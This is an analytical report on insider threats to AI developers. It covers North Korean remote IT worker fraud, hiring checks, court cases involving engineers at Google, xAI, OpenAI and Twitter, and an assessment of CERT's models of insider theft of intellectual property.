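A larger problem with applying the low figure to AI companies is that all 209 were Americans, mostly from the government or armed forces. An AI company that recruits around the world probably has more employees whose parents live under a government willing to use them as leverage. The figure is therefore weak evidence about AI engineers, though it is reasonable evidence about American officials.

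### Pressure on the company

An adversary can also put pressure on the company as a whole, through what RAND calls organisational leverage (a financial or legal hold) and organisationally approved access (leaders who agree to let an outsider in). RAND's examples of these are weak, but it gives a better one under supply chains. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments that took secrecy seriously, and so gained access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. A state would struggle to buy a leading AI company unnoticed, but it could more easily buy a small supplier whose software the company trusts.

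Meta bought Manus, an AI firm that started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion, and Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the deal. The order is well documented, but the Financial Times is the only source for the travel ban. Although Beijing was trying to keep technology in China, not steal it, a government that can stop a company's founders from leaving can also put pressure on the company, wherever it is registered.

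RAND also notes that governments may legally require suppliers to give them access, or make secret agreements with them. This is probably the most realistic form of approved access where an AI company rents computing power abroad, since the data centre's operator could agree without telling the company. If the operator refused, the government could still send soldiers, as Myanmar's government did.

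Training engineers to report suspicious strangers does not address any of this. The relevant decisions are who may invest, which suppliers get access and which countries hold a copy of the weights, and in most companies the board and senior managers make them.

### Two ways to plant an applicant

The planted applicant in RAND's catalogue is an agent prepared long in advance, with her own name and a real degree and work history. Her intelligence service may wait years for her to reach anything valuable, so it has few such agents and chooses their targets carefully.

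North Korea has thousands of IT workers apply for remote jobs under other people's names, at whatever companies will hire them. Most of the workers are after the salary. The FBI says no other country devotes this level of state organisation and technical talent to employment fraud.

The North Korean tech worker scheme relies on real people's identities. In one case, prosecutors said, members of the conspiracy used background-check firms to find Americans whose identities were worth stealing, and they stole at least 80. Lyngaas (2026), in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*, reports that two New Jersey men were sentenced for their part in the conspiracy, one to more than seven years in prison and the other to more than nine. Workers also pay to use real people's accounts on professional networking sites, which may show years of genuine activity.

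Some workers pay freelancers in South Asia or West Africa to apply for as many jobs as possible, or to do the interviews. Others use AI to disguise their faces on video calls, according to Realtid's *Presterade bäst på bolaget*, a Swedish article based on Financial Times reporting. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company Nisos infiltrated a cell that relied on both AI in interviews and a US laptop farm.

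A laptop farm is a home in the United States where a paid helper keeps computers that employers have sent to their new recruits. The helper installs remote-control software, or attaches a device that relays the keyboard, screen and mouse over the internet, so that the worker, often in China, appears to log in from an American address. The FBI says the North Koreans now prefer more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that one raid does less damage.

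Front companies help hide the workers. The New Jersey men set up firms in the state that falsely vouched for the workers' right to work in the United States. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the insider-risk company DTEX Systems, told CNN that staffing agencies increasingly vouch for such workers without knowing who they are. He also said some workers join subcontractors to reach larger targets.

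Once hired, the worker may do the job well. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group said that when he told a client one of its employees was a North Korean agent, the client asked whether he was sure, because the man was one of its best. Other workers pass the work to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. The FBI estimates that the North Korean state receives 85 to 90 per cent of what the workers earn.

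The FBI says that even workers who want only a salary almost always take data, because most must record their screens to prove that they have worked, and the recordings end up on their own machines. For an AI company this would be a serious leak of research ideas, since a recording could capture code, design documents and discussions of training methods, though not a weight file. The weights are at risk because the worker could lend the account to North Korean hackers.

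These workers can still harm a company after it discovers them. According to Fakti.bg's summary, some threatened former managers and their families after losing their jobs, and others demanded money and threatened to publish sensitive company data. In the New Jersey case, a worker took export-controlled data from a defence contractor in California. A company that dismisses such a worker therefore has to treat the case as a possible data theft as well as a hiring mistake. Knoot's scheme brought in over $250,000 from at least four companies and cost them more than $500,000 in audits and repairs, according to Help Net Security's *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track* (2026).

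### How large the scheme is

In September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors in Ohio also charged 14 people, two of whom were arrested. The group allegedly earned over $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and July 2025, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026). The two arrested men, Michael James Bostelle and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo, face charges of wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. The Justice Department did not answer when Greig asked whether their case was connected to the Texas searches (*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, 2026).

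These sums are small. The Ohio group allegedly earned about $43,000 per company over more than six years. Its earnings, the $5 million in the New Jersey case and the $1.2 million in the Knoot and Prince cases total roughly $9 million. The US Treasury estimated that the workers earned nearly $800 million for North Korea in 2024 alone, according to Hyde (2026), in *FBI: North Korean IT Workers Infiltrating Western Workforces*. If that estimate is roughly right, the total from these cases equals little more than 1 per cent of one year's income. The estimate is worldwide, though, and Hyde does not explain how the Treasury reached it.

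Counts of cases are also incomplete. The security company CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026, but it mostly sees its own customers' networks, and Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that the company thinks there are probably many more. The raids do not seem to have ended the problem either, because CrowdStrike found these cases after the Justice Department had announced the seizure of about 200 computers in June 2025.

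Other countries are only starting to find such workers. South Korean police disclosed their first suspected case in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026). A private company had hired the worker for software development, and the police were still investigating.

The link to AI companies is indirect. Realtid reports that AI and machine-learning jobs are particular targets, which makes sense because they pay well and many are remote. Like other large companies, Amazon, which develops its own AI models, has reported stopping suspected workers before they were hired, thousands of them since April 2024. The known victims include a semiconductor distributor, a software developer and a Silicon Valley technology firm that prosecutors did not name. No published case identifies a leading AI developer that hired one of these workers.

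The scheme weakens RAND's assumption that planting an insider costs much more than bribing one. The assumption holds for an agent with a real career behind her, but North Korea uses a stolen name and a helper's spare room instead, so it can afford to lose most of its applicants. Another state could hire the same kinds of helper and freelancer to steal weights rather than earn wages.

### Which hiring checks catch whom

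The FBI recommends what it calls "identity in depth", meaning several checks before and after hiring, because no single sign reliably identifies these workers. The table shows how well the main checks work against both kinds of planted applicant. The entries for the long-prepared agent are inferences, based on her identity and record being real.

| Check | Remote worker under a false name | Long-prepared agent |
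|---|---|---|
| Background check on the name given | May pass, because the name belongs to a real person | Passes |
| Video interview | May pass with a stand-in or an AI disguise | Passes |
| Passport or other identity documents, checked live | Harder to pass | Passes |
| Calls to former employers on independently found numbers | Likely to fail if the career is invented | Passes |
| Starting work at the office | Likely to fail | Passes |
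| Search for remote-control tools on the work laptop | Often exposes the laptop farm | Finds nothing |
| Tight limits on who can copy weights | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

A background check confirms that a person with the applicant's name has a clean record, but a thief may have chosen the name for its clean record, so trusting the check too much can make matters worse. The company also has to establish that the applicant is that person, and helpers make this difficult. The FBI has found helpers taking part in interviews and supplying fingerprints and urine samples for someone else. Checking that the same person appears at the interview, the identity check and the first day of work is therefore more useful than a single meeting in person.

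Some interviewers have tried to expose North Korean applicants by asking them to insult Kim Jong-un, which is dangerous for North Korean citizens. In a video that spread in April 2026, a suspected North Korean applicant pretended not to understand the request and then ended the call. This is one anecdote, and the test would not catch a Nigerian freelancer paid to stand in at the interview.

The FBI also warns against relying on lists of banned names, because they block qualified applicants and may penalize people whose identities the North Koreans stole. The agency expects strict controls of any kind to produce an unusually high number of false alarms, because many honest remote workers also use remote-desktop software or change addresses often.

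None of this does much against an agent prepared long in advance. Even British intelligence hired the Soviet agent Kim Philby, and an AI company knows far less about its applicants than a secret service does. The company might look for unexplained gaps in an applicant's history or ask who paid for her studies, but most people with gaps have ordinary reasons for them. It can screen better after hiring, because only a few employees ever need direct access to the weights. It can check those few much more closely before granting access, and by then it has also seen them work.

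## What have insider cases at AI developers shown?

At least three insider cases at leading AI developers have reached US courts. A jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing designs for AI supercomputers, xAI accused one of its former engineers of taking secrets to OpenAI, and prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with bugging a conference room. None involves a proven theft of model weights. The nearest example of a technology worker convicted of serving a foreign state is an older case at Twitter.

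### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres for training and serving AI models. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the chips, the machines and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded this material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied it into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, more than 1,000 in all. Other totals differ because they measure different things. The first indictment, in 2024, alleged about 500 files. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reported that he uploaded more than 14,000 pages in total, and that the government claimed about 2,400 of them contained trade secrets.

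Ding's ties to Chinese firms began in August 2020, when he and a recruiter named Julian Li started exchanging messages. Li put him in touch with six companies, without success. In May 2022, the month of his first upload, Ding had a video call, arranged by Li, with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up backed by the payments company Ant Group. In June, Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. In August, Yuan asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

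An intelligence officer could have followed the same steps, but so could any start-up that wanted an experienced engineer. Ding also did much on his own initiative. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for large clusters of AI chips. When he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, he named a Google vice-president as a referee. Prosecutors said that Ding controlled the email address he gave for the vice-president and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a planned reference call. On 24 November 2023, while still employed by Google, he told investors in Beijing that his company would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

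### An upload alert, a closed case and a tip

Google detected 66 files that Ding uploaded to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. Some contained information about Google staff, and the security team worried that he might be about to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

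Another check could have exposed him that day. Google compares where an employee's account logs in with where the employee's badge opens a door, and its system should alert the security team to a mismatch. While Ding was in China, his intern scanned his badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December at his request. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy. The investigator later testified that Ding had not seemed to be in the office during the call, so checking that day's badge record might have been enough to expose him.

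In late December an outsider who has not been publicly identified told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access about an hour later, searched his past activity and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

Google's security staff explained at the trial why they had missed the uploads. Copying text into notes removed the authors' names and folder locations that the monitoring software used to recognise confidential documents. The software that tracks uploads and downloads also recorded about six million events a day. Even on his first day of uploading, when Ding uploaded 129 files, he accounted for roughly one event in 46,000 if each file counted as one event. Once investigators had his name, they found what he had done within hours.

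Neither explanation would easily apply to weights, because a checkpoint is too large to paste into a notes app or hide among ordinary uploads. The Ding case is therefore good evidence of how designs and documents can leave a company, but weak evidence of how well the same company would guard a weight file.

### What the courts decided about Ding

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the evidence for this was that Ding had cited China's national AI policies to investors, applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and intended to help two state-controlled entities with computing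 projects.

Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding of no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government". The dates also weakened the prosecution's case. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge asked what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he took the files, but the evidence that he hoped to earn money from the Chinese government came from late 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that in an earlier order Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

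The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives $25,000.

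Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him. The government can impose sanctions without a trial, so they add little to the evidence about whom he worked for.

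The press still sometimes describes Ding as a Chinese agent. An October article in Mint reported that he had been convicted of giving the material to China, but by then the judge had overturned the espionage counts. Prosecutors had also offered no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone. Going by the theft convictions that remain, Ding was an insider acting in his own interest who wanted to have his own company. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the ruling depended on the distinction between commercial firms in China and the Chinese state. Ding could still have passed on what he remembered, and a search of his accounts would not show that.

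It is also unclear how much harm the theft did. An expert witness thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets, but he was testifying for Ding's defence. Even if he was right, a competitor may save months of work by learning which designs Google chose.

### xAI's dispute with OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring Xuechen Li, one of the first engineers to work on xAI's chatbot Grok, to get at xAI's trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). The dismissal was with prejudice (Chen, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, 2026), so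 xAI cannot file the same claim again, although it can appeal.

Lin's reasoning bears on any company that hires from its competitors. She objected that xAI had treated questions about a candidate's past work as if they amounted to a transfer of secrets, and she pointed to the lack of evidence that Li had shared information about xAI in his interview, according to Asan (2026), *ABD'de, xAI'ın "ticari sırlarını çaldığı" iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü*, a Turkish report based on the Wall Street Journal. RAND's bribery vector would cover a rival paying an engineer to bring files with her but not hiring her for her experience, and an outsider may struggle to tell which happened.

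xAI has also sued Li himself. Lin's ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and leaves open whether he took anything, so the claim against him remains an allegation. Mint mentions similar litigation between Apple and OpenAI over employees who allegedly took confidential files to new jobs. Its account of these disputes involves rival companies and no foreign state.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025.

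The device that OpenAI called sophisticated could have been homemade. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies it as a small development board from the Chinese manufacturer Seeed Studio, with a microphone, a camera sensor and a memory card. Hobbyists use such boards, so the manufacturer's nationality is not evidence of a Chinese connection. Investigators also found that a chatbot account tied to Alfozan's wife had been used to ask about building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

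OpenAI says its own AI models helped trace the device to one employee. Much of the other evidence in the complaint is physical. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that cameras filmed Alfozan nearly a dozen times in September near the room, which he was not authorised to use. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, and it allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. On 5 October staff opened an unattended bag elsewhere in the office and found his wallet, identification and a second recorder. He had also allegedly used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. These searches might have raised suspicion earlier, but anyone who organises meetings makes similar ones.

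The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said he was not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

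That statement did not cover what people had said aloud. In November, prosecutors claimed that Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, and that he had uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox. Some allegedly contained possible trade secrets. The filing, described in Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), also mentioned photographs of a partnership document marked confidential. OpenAI says the device was installed about 28 September. If both accounts are right, he had been recording by some other means for weeks before anybody noticed.

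The evidence of a Saudi government role is weaker. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had frequent contact with people affiliated with the government, including an unnamed member of the royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also say that a member of the Saudi military paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son after his arrest. A Saudi citizen may well know officials. The flight is harder to explain, but a relative or friend in the military could have paid for it. Alfozan denies that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

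In October a judge ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk. On 24 November the court released him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government. Alfozan must pay half the bond himself, and three long-term friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and the court expects to try him in January 2027. The bail decision does not settle who, if anyone, he was recording for, and prosecutors could still bring further charges.

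### Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter

In 2022, a US jury convicted Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, which had paid him for private information about the kingdom's critics. The court sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Of the four cases, his best fits RAND's bribery vector, because he was convicted of spying for a state and prosecutors showed what it had paid.

The Twitter case is a limited guide to weight theft because Twitter was a social network, not an AI developer, and Saudi Arabia wanted personal details about particular users, which are small enough to read off a screen. Prosecutors suspect a link to the same government in the Alfozan case, which gives them a reason to investigate his contacts but is not evidence against him.

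### Four cases, two catalogues

The table applies RAND's and MITRE's categories to the four cases. The ATT&CK codes are inferences from court papers and press accounts, and the entries for Li and Alfozan are based on allegations.

| Case and status | Access held | Outside party proved | Nearest RAND vector | Steps ATT&CK could code | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google: convicted of theft, appealing | Designs and software for AI data centres | No state; he meant to benefit his own start-up | None of the human vectors; a lone insider (OC3) | Valid Accounts (T1078); Data from Information Repositories (T1213); Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) | An outside tip |
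| Li, xAI: claim against OpenAI dismissed | Work on Grok | None | Bribery, if a rival had paid for files | Depends on how any files left | Unclear |
| Alfozan, OpenAI: pleaded not guilty | Offices and internal tools; not the bugged room | None | Planted device | Data from Information Repositories (T1213); Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) | Staff found the device |
| Abouammo, Twitter: convicted in 2022 | Private user data | Saudi Arabia | Bribery | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Unclear |

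ATT&CK describes Ding's copying fairly well. An analyst could match each step from the internal library to his private account with a technique, and a sensor that recognised the pasted text might have caught him. But ATT&CK has no technique for the video call with Yuan, the job offer or the investor conference, from which Google would have learned far more about his purpose. Alfozan's alleged recorder also fits badly. The Audio Capture technique (T1123) covers intruders who record through a victim's computer, and a separate recorder that only drew power from a television would leave nothing in the computer's logs.

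None of these cases is publicly known to involve frontier weights. Ding took designs and documents, prosecutors accuse Alfozan mainly of recording conversations, and Abouammo passed on personal data. The lack of weight thefts among these cases could mean that insiders seldom try to take weights, that controls on weights work better than controls on documents, or that companies have kept such thefts quiet or never noticed them. Four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. A recording of an executive meeting could still help someone plan a theft of weights.

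No case at an AI developer involves a proven approach by an intelligence officer. Ding met a commercial recruiter and a start-up's chairman, and prosecutors have yet to prove that Alfozan's Saudi contacts asked him for anything. Abouammo did work for a state, but Mint's account of his case does not identify who first approached him. The cases therefore do not support any particular score for bribery at an AI company.

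Press reports explain how two of the four cases were discovered, and neither was discovered through network monitoring. An outsider told Google about Ding, and OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the room. Two cases are too few to conclude that monitoring is ineffective. If it caught half of all insiders, any two would both escape it a quarter of the time. The sample is also skewed, because a company that spots an odd upload on the first day can dismiss the employee and avoid a public trial, and nobody outside would hear about it. Google did get an alert about Ding in December 2023, and the failure was partly in how its investigator responded.

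Mint quotes Randy Watt, the head of a firm that sells security assessments, as saying that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". He gives no basis for the number, and his firm benefits if companies believe it. The 19 months that Ding went undetected and the weeks of alleged recordings at OpenAI are better reasons to suspect that some insiders have not been caught.

MiraclePlus published a summary of Ding's company and a biography the day after his presentation, more than a month before the tip. A search for his name could have found them, and taking documents while preparing to start a business is a familiar pattern in CERT's research on theft. But searching for outside businesses run by any employee would turn up many harmless ones, and employees could reasonably object to the surveillance. Google could have avoided these problems by searching only for Ding on 8 December,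 when it already had a reason to ask whether he had another job.

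## What do CERT's insider models explain?

CERT's researchers have collected cases like Ding's since 2002 and turned them into diagrams of how one event leads to another, from an employee's early pride in a product to the day he leaves with the files. The diagrams explain fairly well how people take work to a new job or their own business, but explain much less about how an outside party recruits an employee.

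### From case files to diagrams

The work began as a joint study with the US Secret Service, in which researchers analysed about 150 incidents from 1996 to 2002 by reading case documents and interviewing people involved. Cappelli, Desai and colleagues write in *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat (MERIT)* that they feared companies would split up the resulting statistics, with each department acting on its own finding. So they started the MERIT project to show how the causes of an incident affect one another over time. Their first model covered sabotage of computer systems.

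*An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) describes the case files behind the models. CERT's staff record each case under the same headings, such as the insider's dealings with colleagues, disappointed expectations, signs of planning, and how the employer found out. One heading covers recruitment and accomplices. The sources range from investigators' notes to newspaper articles, so some files have large gaps.

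The researchers then draw a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point is a feedback loop. In a reinforcing loop, each round strengthens the next. For example, an engineer who works longer hours on a training system feels more ownership of it, and so works longer still. In a balancing loop, the effect holds back its cause. A theft creates a chance of discovery, for instance, and fear of discovery discourages further theft.

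In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) applied this method to 48 thefts that US prosecutors had taken to court. After long group discussions, they settled on two patterns, the Entitled Independent with 27 cases and the Ambitious Leader with 21. An extract from CERT's own book, *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, published by InformIT, also describes the split as roughly even. Very few of the thieves sold what they took, although the researchers had expected most to want money. The others wanted an advantage in a new job or business, or meant to give the material to a foreign government or organisation.

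Moore and colleagues warn that nobody can confidently generalise from these cases to other thefts, and that further testing would probably need richer data. The study also has no comparison group. Learning that a third of a group of thieves disliked their jobs, for example, is of little use to an employer who doesn't know what share of honest leavers disliked theirs.

### The Entitled Independent

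An Entitled Independent acts mostly alone. In the diagram, he starts as an employee who wants to contribute. As he invests time in a product, he comes to see it as his own, especially if he already tends to feel entitled. Praise can strengthen the feeling. One employee whom the researchers considered a significant risk had heard that his efforts saved the company "millions of dollars".

Then the insider's employer disappoints him, perhaps by refusing a raise, promotion or move. His loyalty falls and he looks for other work. Once a competitor makes him an offer, he has both a grievance and a use for the information. He copies it shortly before he leaves, usually with access he already has. In 52 per cent of the 27 cases, the insider stole something within a month of resigning. Fewer than a quarter explicitly deceived their employer, perhaps because they thought the information belonged to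 them.

Some of these steps have less support than the diagram suggests. In two thirds of the 27 cases, the thief reached the last step with no recorded sign of dissatisfaction. Entitlement is even harder to measure. Besides interviews in some cases, the researchers relied on the finding that 60 per cent of the thieves had either helped develop what they took or signed an agreement about who owned it. Only 37 per cent had helped develop it, and signing an agreement is poor evidence that someone feels like the owner. Also, 37 per cent, possibly including some of the same people, took the material just in case they ever needed it, which they could do without a grievance or a job offer.

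The percentages are also rough. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009) put the same measure of entitlement at nearly 75 per cent, based on 35 cases. The figure fell by about 15 points when CERT widened its definition and added 13 cases.

### The Ambitious Leader

In the second pattern, a leader gets insiders to steal for a larger purpose, such as launching a competing product. Disappointment matters much less here, with signs of it in only 10 per cent of cases, because the leader promises greater rewards. The head of public finance at one securities firm had his staff collect documents to take to a competitor. He sent in everyone's resignation over a weekend, and the whole group started work at the competitor the following week.

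In 11 of the 21 cases, the lead insider had authorisation for only part of the target. Leaders usually recruited colleagues to reach the rest, though one insider asked her supervisor for a special project that gave her more access, weeks before she left the country with a company laptop. Dividing access among employees therefore forces a thief to involve more people and plan for longer. An AI company could divide access to its weights for the same reason.

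Moore and colleagues suggest that the planning reinforces itself, because people find a scheme harder to abandon once they have invested time in it and accomplices depend on them. They cite psychological research on sunk costs, but concede that they cannot know whether this effect explains these cases.

The planning also gives the employer more to notice. All 21 cases had some behavioural or technical sign beforehand. For several years, one insider travelled abroad in suspicious patterns and logged in remotely while claiming sick leave. But the researchers identified these signs after they knew who the thief was, and they are harder to recognise for a manager who sees them one at a time.

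Many Ambitious Leader cases lacked the ringleader and team that the model's name suggests. About 19 per cent of the 48 thefts, or nine, involved insiders working together, so at least 12 of the 21 Ambitious Leader cases had a single insider. In those cases the leader was presumably an outsider, or a foreign country to which the insider felt loyal. Moore and colleagues count such loyalty as implicit recruitment.

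### Thefts for a foreign beneficiary

CERT separately studied thefts that benefit foreign governments or organisations. Spooner, Cappelli and colleagues (2009), in *Spotlight On*, found ten among more than 300 insider cases. Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in a *Spotlight On* update, found 29 among more than 700. In each of the 29, the insider used a computer system to steal from an organisation in the United States. The researchers left out thefts of classified or export-controlled government information.

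Of the 29 cases, 27 involved men. More than 70 per cent of the insiders were scientists or engineers, compared with 21 per cent in thefts for domestic organisations. In 22 cases the beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth, and CERT suggests that loyalty to that country may override loyalty to the employer. Engineers may also choose a job in their country of birth because they speak the language or have family nearby, and the figures do not show which of these reasons applied.

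The insiders took source code, designs and formulas, including one formula that had cost over half a billion dollars to develop. In 18 of the 23 cases where the researchers could tell, the insider took material outside his own job as well as material related to it. Tighter access limits would have obstructed most of these people but might not have been enough, because insiders without authorised computer access bribed colleagues, stole credentials or tricked people into helping.

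Collins and colleagues also asked who influenced whom. In 11 cases, the insider approached the foreign organisation and received no apparent help with the theft. In six, the foreign organisation made the first contact and supplied money or technical means. The remaining 12 involved some communication, but it was unclear who started it. CERT counted both the six and the 12 as externally influenced, 18 in total, although only the six are clear recruitments.

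One of the summaries closely resembles the recruitment of Fondren and Bergersen. A senior research engineer accepted an invitation to lecture in his country of birth, where a company offered him consulting work. The company paid him more than $150,000 over more than five years for trade secrets worth an estimated $45 million or more. He had the payments sent to relatives. His employer discovered the theft only when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for that company.

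Chance and colleagues exposed other thieves. Spooner and colleagues describe six insiders or pairs who took material to new employers, and none of the accounts gives an automatic alert as the first sign:

- US customs officers stopped one engineer at random and found confidential documents in her luggage.
- Someone at a product demonstration recognised another company's software.
- A laboratory employee noticed that a large amount of material was missing.
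- A researcher had downloaded more than ten times as many documents as the next-highest user, but his employer investigated only after he announced that he was joining a competitor.
- In the other two cases, colleagues' observations helped raise the alarm, but only around the time the insider resigned.

Technical checks sometimes catch insiders. InformIT describes a routine audit of encrypted web traffic that found that a departing employee had sent source code to a foreign server four times.

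### How well Ding fits

The table sets the facts of the Ding case beside the percentages in Moore and colleagues' 2011 study.

| Feature | Entitled Independent (27) | Ambitious Leader (21) | Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took material from own area of work | 74% | 86% | Yes, at least in part |
| Signs of dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% | None reported |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | Yes |
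| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | Yes, about 19 months |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | Uploaded 66 files in that month |
| Explicitly deceived the employer | 22% | 43% | Yes |

The first step of the Entitled Independent model fits Ding only loosely. His remark that knowledge stops being confidential once a person leaves a job sounds like a claim of ownership. But he also acknowledged that the documents were confidential, and he copied them through a notes app, which suggests he knew he should not take them. There is no public sign of the second step, a refused request or other disappointment.

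The job offer fits the model better, since in the model an outside proposal turns dissatisfaction into a plan. But Ding's first upload came the month before Yuan offered him the job. The last step fits worst, because the Entitled Independent typically copies files and leaves, whereas Ding copied documents for almost a year and then stayed at Google for more than seven months.

Under CERT's rules, Ding would probably count as an Ambitious Leader. He planned a new business and communicated with a foreign company that stood to benefit, and the 2013 study gave that label to all 18 of its externally influenced cases. But nobody has shown that he recruited a colleague to steal, and his intern only scanned a badge. The label would also overstate how far he acted as somebody's agent, since the judge found that he meant to benefit himself and his start-up.

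Spooner and colleagues advise companies to keep records of access to critical files for at least a month and to review them when someone resigns. In late December 2023, a one-month record would have covered Ding's last 66 uploads but none of the 1,000 or more files from 2022 and 2023. Google found those because its records went back further. Across the 48 cases, 56 per cent of insiders stole something within a month of leaving, so a review limited to that month could have missed up to 21 of the 48.

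### The missing handler

A recruited employee differs from the thieves in both of CERT's models mainly because her handler usually wants her to stay in her job. Ana Montes spied for well over a decade without a resignation that would have prompted a review of her files. By contrast, fewer than a third of the insiders in the 2011 study stole for more than a month, though one woman sent documents to a foreign company for almost two years.

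The diagrams also have no variable for a handler's payments, requests or reassurance. A competitor's proposal appears as a single event that pushes an already willing employee, and most of the causes before it are inside the firm. A manager who followed the Entitled Independent model would watch for complaints about promotion, but the engineer who writes paid reports for a consultant might have no complaints.

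CERT's cases include outside recruiters, though its diagrams barely show them. Moore and colleagues report that someone outside the organisation actively recruited the insider in a quarter of the 48 thefts. One recruiter, who falsely claimed to own a competing business, befriended a job-hunting employee online. She was reluctant at first but gradually sent him more and more confidential information. The fake consultancies in the Five Eyes warning operate the same way, except that they are connected to a state. The case is good evidence that a false story can work on an ordinary company employee.

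Moore and colleagues mention coercion only once, noting that an insider who has taken part in a theft can then be blackmailed, which helps explain why she continues. They describe no case in which someone threatened an employee into starting. They also leave out planted applicants, and the first variable in their model, a desire to contribute to the organisation, would hardly apply to someone who joined to steal from it.

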